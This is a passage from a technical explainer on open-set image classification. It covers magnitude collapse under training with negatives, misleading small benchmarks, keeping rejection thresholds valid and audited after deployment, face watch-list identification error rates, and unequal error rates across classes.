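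Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute this to what they call magnitude collapse. Outlier exposure and objectosphere shorten the feature vectors of negative examples. If a negative class looks like a known one, the network cannot shorten the features of one without also pulling those of the other towards zero. Near zero, all logits are similar. The features of different known classes overlap with each other and with those of unknown inputs, so no score computed afterwards can recover the lost distinctions.

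The measured feature lengths support this account. On P3, known images had much shorter features under these two methods than under plain training. Differences in average feature length between known classes accounted for up to 38% of the variation in their CCRs on P3, but often less than 10% on the easier P1. The methods mainly harm classification of the known classes that resemble negatives, so an average over all classes understates the harm to those classes.

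A smaller experiment showed the effect clearly. The known classes were handwritten digits, the negatives were the letters a to m, and the unknowns were the letters n to z. The negatives therefore included "i" and "l", which can look just like "1" when handwritten. Depending on the score, the CCR for the digit 1 was 94.1% to 97.6% with plain training, 65.7% to 86.6% with outlier exposure, and 58.1% to 88.7% with objectosphere. Most other digits stayed above 96% with both outlier exposure and objectosphere.

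The extra class avoids the collapse because it gives negatives their own output. To assign a high probability to "other", the network must make that output much larger than the rest, which requires fairly long features that point in a new direction. On ImageNet, its feature lengths were similar to those from plain training. Ambiguous negatives can still cause errors, however. In the digit experiment, its CCR for the digit 1 ranged from 67.0% to 94.8%, because some handwritten ones and "l"s have the same shape.

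Earlier work had blamed poor results with outlier exposure on the choice of negatives. Van den Bergh and colleagues got good results with the extra class using the same images, which showed that the training method matters too. They repeated the P2 test with a transformer and found the same pattern.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* used the same three ImageNet tests but was more favourable to the entropic loss, reporting that it improved almost all the scores. The two papers disagree partly because they emphasise different results. Van den Bergh and colleagues also found that, with the MSP, outlier exposure raised the area under the OSCR curve from 75.6 to 77.4 on P1 and from 64.9 to 66.9 on P2. Outlier exposure reduced performance mostly on P3, at low FPRs, and with scores that depend on feature length.

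The extra class can lower open-set accuracy when the threshold has to be chosen in advance. On P2, it raised the AUROC of the MSP from 0.80 to 0.85, but open-set accuracy at the chosen threshold fell from 76.4% to 65.2%. On P3, open-set accuracy fell from 78.2% to 70.7%. The unknown examples in the validation data came from the same negative classes used in training, and the network had learned to give those classes very low known-class probabilities. A low threshold was therefore enough to reject them, but it was probably too low to reject new classes. With PostMax, open-set accuracy on P2 hardly changed, from 79.4% to 79.2%.

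An engineer who trains with negatives should therefore choose θ with surrogates from classes other than those negatives. When the negatives resemble known classes, the extra class is the safest of the three methods to try first, preferably scored with PostMax or GHOST as well as the MSP.

### Why small benchmarks mislead

An engineer who relied on the CIFAR tests would have made the wrong choices for ImageNet. In those tests, outlier exposure and objectosphere do well, and GHOST looks almost useless at low FPRs. Small tests leave out the conditions that cause trouble at scale. With only four known classes, few negatives resemble any of them, so magnitude collapse is unlikely to appear.

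The classes also differ in ways that have little to do with recognising objects. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks that has to reject bees, porcupines and babies. It might succeed by using differences in colour or texture, and four classes are too few for it to learn what counts as a new kind of vehicle.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark by Vaze and colleagues uses subjects whose classes are more clearly defined. It covers 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants, and treats half of each as known. People had labelled every bird image for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues used the frequency of each attribute to measure how closely each unknown species resembles the known ones, then divided the unknown species into easier and harder groups. A fourth part of the benchmark treats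 the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes as known and selects 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard unknown classes by their distance from the known classes in the WordNet hierarchy.

The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones mattered much more than their number. Moving from the easy to the hard ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

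Cruz and colleagues object that the hard ImageNet classes are so similar to the known ones that they test fine distinctions between categories rather than typical open-set recognition. This may be a fair objection for a general object recogniser, but the unknown inputs to a bird classifier will mostly be other birds, so the hard classes are the relevant ones for it.

Large collections can also give misleading results if their "unknown" images contain known objects. *GHOST* examined the unknown images that its networks mislabelled most confidently. Those from Places and SUN, two collections of scenes, appeared to show members of the known classes. A system that accepts such an image may be right, but the test counts it as a false positive. NINCO is a more reliable test because its images were checked to exclude known ImageNet objects.

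The Semantic Shift Benchmark provides no negative examples, so it cannot by itself show whether training with them is safe. P1 to P3 can show this because they vary how closely the negatives resemble the known classes. An engineer can make the same comparison on their own data by dividing the available outside classes into three groups, one for training, one for choosing θ and one for the final test, with some close relatives of the known classes in each.

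## Keeping a threshold valid once the system is in use

A threshold that passed its final test keeps its measured error rates only while the inputs and the classifier stay the same. In the worked example with θ at 0.9, the system rejects 15% of known inputs and 75% of unknown ones. If one input in ten is unknown, it rejects 21% of all inputs. The table compares this starting point with four faults, using invented figures for each.

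| What changes | All inputs rejected | Accepted inputs with the right label | Rejected inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 96% | 36% |
| Unknowns rise to 30% of inputs | 33% | 88% | 68% |
| New unknowns resemble known classes, so URR falls to 25% | 16% | 90% | 16% |
| Known classes look different, so the system rejects 28% of them and mislabels 3% | 33% | 92% | 23% |
| A new model gives lower scores, so 0.9 acts as 0.99 did | 45% | 98% | 20% |

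When unknowns become more common, CCR and FPR stay the same, but precision drops and a different θ may have a lower expected cost.

Unknowns that resemble known classes are harder to notice, because the rejection rate falls and the system seems to be working better. An unexplained rise in one label is a warning sign. For example, if bivalves became common, the plankton classifier would report a rise in gastropods.

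Known classes can look different because of fog, a new sensor or a dirty lens. In the table, this change gives the same rejection rate as the rise in unknowns, so somebody has to look at the rejected inputs to tell the two apart. Comparing cameras also helps, since a dirty lens affects only one of them.

A new model changes every score at once, so the rejection rate usually jumps on the day of release. Engineers can catch this beforehand by running the new model on a fixed set of known examples and surrogates.

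### Temperature scaling changes what θ means

A change to the system can invalidate θ even if it doesn't change any predicted label. For example, temperature scaling, a common way to make a network's probabilities match its accuracy, divides all the logits by the same positive number T before softmax.

Engineers choose T using held-out known examples. Networks are often overconfident, so T is usually above 1, which lowers the MSP. The clear photograph of a dog from the first section had logits of 5, 1 and −1 and an MSP of 0.98. With T = 2, its MSP is 0.84, so it no longer passes a threshold of 0.9.

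With two classes, an exact conversion exists. The MSP depends only on the lead of one logit over the other, and T divides that lead, so the new threshold θ′ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\theta'}{1-\theta'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

For θ = 0.9 and T = 2, θ′ is 0.75, and the system accepts exactly the same inputs as before. With three or more classes, no conversion works in general, because temperature scaling can change the order of the inputs:

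| Logits | MSP with T = 1 | MSP with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, −5 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

In the first row, the top class's logit leads the other two by 2 and 10. In the second, it leads both by 3. At T = 1, the close rival in the first row reduces the top class's probability more than the two weaker rivals in the second row do together, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts only the second input. A higher T shrinks all the leads, so the number of rivals matters more and the second input's top probability drops below the first's. After this scaling, any threshold that accepts the second input also accepts the first.

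Unlike squaring the probabilities, temperature scaling can change the OSCR curve, except at its right-hand end. An engineer who scales the logits should therefore choose θ again by the same procedure and remeasure CCR and FPR.

Temperature scaling also does little to correct confidence on unknown classes. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten, with a threshold on the highest probability. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Scaling reduced this error from 0.069 to 0.011 on a closed-set test. With unknown classes in the test, the error fell only from 0.346 to 0.230, and on images of house numbers only from 0.220 to 0.204. The two-factor identity predicts this, because engineers choose the temperature T using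 known examples alone.

### Estimating the share of unknowns from the rejection rate

A system in use doesn't know which of its inputs are unknown, but it can count how many it rejects. Let u be the share of unknown inputs and R the known rejection rate. The overall rejection rate is then r = (1 − u)R + u·URR, and solving for u gives

$$u = \frac{r - R}{\text{URR} - R}$$

With R at 15% and URR at 75%, a rejection rate of 25% implies that 10/60 of the inputs, or about 17%, are unknown.

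The formula divides by URR − R, which magnifies any sampling error in r. For 1,000 independent inputs, the 95% margin of error on a rejection rate of 25% is about 2.7 points. Dividing by 0.6 gives a margin of 4.5 points on the estimated share of unknowns, so the share could be anywhere from 12% to 21%. With 10,000 inputs, the margin on the share shrinks to 1.4 points. If URR is only slightly higher than R, the estimate is too imprecise to be useful at any realistic sample size.

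The formula also assumes that R and URR still have their test values. This requires the same model, the same kinds of unknown, and known classes that have not changed in appearance or proportions. If the true URR were 50%, a rejection rate of 25% would mean that 29% of inputs are unknown. If fog raised R to 25% and no unknowns arrived, the formula would give 17%. Unknowns that resemble known classes can instead make the estimate too low. In the third row of the first table, the formula gives under 2%, although 10% of inputs are unknown.

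Repeating the estimate at another threshold is an easy way to check the test rates, because the system can store every MSP. At θ = 0.7, the worked example has an R of 6.5% and a URR of 55%, so a 17% share of unknowns should put about 14.6% of scores below 0.7. If only 10% of scores are that low, the estimate at 0.7 is 7%. In a large sample, chance would not explain a gap this big between the two estimates, so at least one of the test rates no longer holds. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rates still hold, since a fault can shift both estimates by similar amounts.

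### Auditing accepted and rejected inputs

Only labels from people can settle what the rejection rate leaves open. In an audit, checkers label a random sample of accepted inputs and compare their answers with the system's. For a sample of n inputs with a measured precision P, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

With 400 checked labels and a precision of 76%, this is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

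The audit also tests the estimate above. If 17% of inputs are unknown and the test rates hold, 93% of accepted inputs should have the right label. If the audit finds 76%, at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Checkers should record whether each error is an unknown input or a mislabelled known one, because the remedies differ.

Auditing rejected inputs as well removes the need for the old R and URR. Let a be the share of unknowns among accepted inputs and b their share among rejected ones. Then

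$$u = a(1-r) + br, \qquad \text{URR} = \frac{br}{u}, \qquad R = \frac{(1-b)\,r}{1-u}$$

Suppose the system rejects 25% of inputs (r), and the audits find unknowns in 5.6% of accepted inputs and 50% of rejected ones. Then unknowns make up 17% of all inputs (u), and the system rejects 75% of unknowns (URR) and 15% of knowns (R). All three figures are unchanged since the test. With 400 labels each from the accepted and rejected inputs, the margin of error on u is about 2 percentage points.

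A small audit can still miss a fault in a single class. If 400 labels are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has 40, and the margin of error on an estimate of 76% is 13 points. When one label becomes unexpectedly common, checkers should take an extra sample of inputs with that label and leave that sample out of the overall estimate. The formulas also assume that the checkers are right, which is doubtful when people find the classes hard to tell apart.

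A monitoring procedure can combine these measurements:

1. Store the MSP, most probable class, source and time of every input, including rejected ones, together with the version of the model, T and θ.
2. At regular intervals, compute the rejection rate and the count of each label for every camera or site, and compare them with the test results and with earlier periods.
3. Estimate the share of unknowns at θ and at one other threshold.
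4. Audit random accepted and rejected inputs on a fixed schedule, and again whenever the previous two steps show an unexplained change.
5. If only the mix has changed, choose θ again for the new mix. If unknowns of a new kind are getting through, add examples of them to the surrogates. If known classes look different, collect labelled examples in the new conditions and retrain or choose θ again.
6. Before releasing any change to the model or its inputs, choose θ again and repeat the final test.

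Adjusting θ automatically with a simple rule can make matters worse. Suppose the system moves θ to hold the rejection rate at 21%, and the share of unknowns rises from 10% to 50%. In the worked example, θ would fall from 0.9 to between 0.5 and 0.7, and FPR would rise from 25% to about 60%.

*PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates thresholds more selectively, for a system that sorts a stream of images into known and newly discovered classes. It sets the initial thresholds by simulating discovery on the known classes, then adjusts them using only well-established new groups. The paper also warns that mistakes early in a stream are hard to correct and tend to spread. Automatic adjustment therefore still needs regular audits.

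### Searching for a face on a watch-list

These problems arise in face identification. At a casino, for example, a camera photographs each visitor, and a network turns the photograph into features. The system compares these with the stored features of everyone on a watch-list and raises an alert if the highest similarity score reaches a threshold. The people on the list act as known classes, and everyone else is unknown.

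This decision rule has the same form as a threshold on the MSP, but similarity scores don't sum to one as class probabilities do, so the floor of 1/K does not apply. Adding a person to the list leaves the existing scores unchanged, so the highest score can only stay the same or rise. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, doubted that one fixed threshold would suit every stage of such a system, because what counts as unknown changes as the operator enrols more people.

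The field uses two error rates, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR). FPIR is the share of searches for unenrolled people that return anyone at or above the threshold, so it matches the FPR used so far. FNIR is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. If only the top match counts, FNIR equals 1 − CCR.

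Patrick Grother runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, calculates FPIR from the false match rate (FMR), the chance that two photographs of different people score above the threshold:

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N \approx N \cdot \text{FMR}$$

where N is the number of people on the list. With 500 known cheats on the list and an FMR of one in a million, FPIR is one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system raises about five false alerts. If one of the listed cheats also visits and the system recognises that person, only one alert in six is correct. A list ten times as long would produce about 50 false alerts a day at the same threshold. Some algorithms avoid this and keep FPIR roughly constant as the list grows.

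NIST's public ranking compares algorithms at an FPIR of 0.3%, according to slides on NIST's website by ROC, a face recognition vendor. In April 2025, the best algorithm had an error rate of 0.07% when searching 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The best results have probably improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in the mugshot searches and had cut its own errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since 2025, but it published no absolute rates.

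Even an FPIR of 0.3% would mean 30 false alerts a day at the casino. These tests also use fairly good photographs, and surveillance images are often much worse.

#### Agreement among networks instead of a threshold

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (July 2026) measured how badly poor image quality can disrupt a fixed threshold and tested an alternative that ignores the size of the scores. Ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights each name the most similar enrolled person. If all ten name the same person, the system treats the photograph as showing somebody enrolled. Otherwise, it rejects the photograph.

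The researchers searched for 2,123 people, with and without other photographs of them in the gallery of enrolled people. They combined nine galleries with four levels of image quality, giving 36 conditions. For comparison, they used a fixed similarity threshold of 0.495, set on good photographs, and a threshold reset for each condition to make the two error rates equal. No deployed system could reset its threshold this way, because doing so requires knowing whether each person searched for is enrolled.

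These are the results for a gallery of 12,926 people with two photographs each. Each cell gives the share of enrolled people accepted, then the share of others rejected:

| Rule | Original photographs | Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten networks agree | 100% / 93.9% | 84.2% / 96.7% | 33.0% / 98.4% |
| Fixed threshold | 99.8% / 99.8% | 33.0% / 100% | 0.9% / 100% |
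| Threshold reset for each condition | 99.8% / 99.8% | 89.5% / 89.2% | 64.4% / 65.1% |

The fixed threshold was nearly perfect on good photographs but rejected almost every enrolled person on the worst ones. The reset threshold fell from 0.495 to 0.373 and then 0.322 as photo quality dropped. Changing the gallery had a much smaller effect.

The formula for the share of unknowns would be badly wrong here. If half the searches at 18 × 18 pixels were for enrolled people, the fixed threshold would reject 83.5% of all photographs. With R and URR from the good photographs, the formula would then give 84% as the share of people not enrolled, when the true share is 50%.

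Agreement among the networks held up better on poor images. It had the best average of the two rates, or tied for the best, in 25 of the 27 conditions with degraded photographs. When it accepted an enrolled person in the worst photographs, it identified that person correctly 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the reset threshold.

Agreement's advantage over thresholds is smaller than these figures suggest, because the reset threshold was chosen to balance the errors, not to maximise accuracy. On the worst photographs, a threshold chosen for accuracy beat agreement by 1.3 to 2.2 points in all four galleries for which Pangelinan and colleagues report it. But choosing that threshold also required knowledge that no deployed system has, so agreement remains more practical.

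The trade-off also remains when the system requires networks to agree, and the number of networks acts as another kind of threshold. With one photograph per enrolled person and good image quality, going from two networks to ten raised the share of unenrolled people rejected from 65% to 94%. On the worst images, the same change lowered the share of enrolled people accepted from 52% to 28%.

The result on good photographs is the most serious objection to using the method for a watch-list. Accepting 6% of people who are not enrolled would cause about 600 false alerts a day at the casino. The method looks more useful for an investigator with a few poor images than for a camera that scans every visitor. Real surveillance images may also give different results, since the study degraded good photographs artificially. All of its subjects were Black men, and its largest gallery had about a thousandth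 as many people as NIST's.

Poor images can cause false alerts as well as missed matches. Grother shows a face of only 32 × 24 pixels that gets a high similarity score against a photograph of a different person, and advises keeping such inputs out of the network. A simple way to do this is to check for a minimum image size before scoring. People can also deliberately create inputs that score high, so a threshold alone is not a security barrier.

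### One threshold, unequal treatment

A threshold can meet its overall limits and still work badly for particular classes. *GHOST* measured how much the CCR of the MSP varied between classes on the four main collections of unknown images. The standard deviation ranged from 38% of the average CCR on OpenImage-O to 60% on the hard ImageNet classes. If the average CCR were 60%, a standard deviation of 45% of that average would be 27 points. With 50 test images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 7 points.

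The inequality between classes also grows as the threshold rises. *GHOST* compared the 10% of classes with the highest closed-set accuracy to the 10% with the lowest. With the MSP, CCR fell much faster for the low-accuracy classes as the system rejected more unknowns, probably because similar classes receive some of the probability even when the predicted label is right. The GHOST score reduced the variation between classes by roughly 40% to 55% on the four collections. Separate thresholds are another option for classes with enough validation data.

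Face recognition shows the same problem for unknown inputs. Grother reports one algorithm's false match rates at a single threshold, comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. In one-to-many searches with one algorithm, a threshold that gave an FPIR of one in 500 for Eastern European women gave one in 16 for East Asian women. Who is falsely flagged therefore depends on who walks past the camera and who is on the list, and an overall FPIR does not show this.

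Unequal rejection across classes also affects monitoring. Suppose ten known classes are equally common, and the threshold rejects 10% of the inputs from each of nine classes and 60% from the tenth, which gives 15% overall. If the tenth class grows from 10% to 30% of known inputs, the overall rate rises to 25%, even though the inputs within each class look the same as before and no unknowns have arrived. The formula would again give an estimate of 17% unknown inputs. Stored predictions can reveal this error, because many of the additional rejected inputs will have the tenth class as their most probable label, and an audit of those inputs will show that they belong to it.
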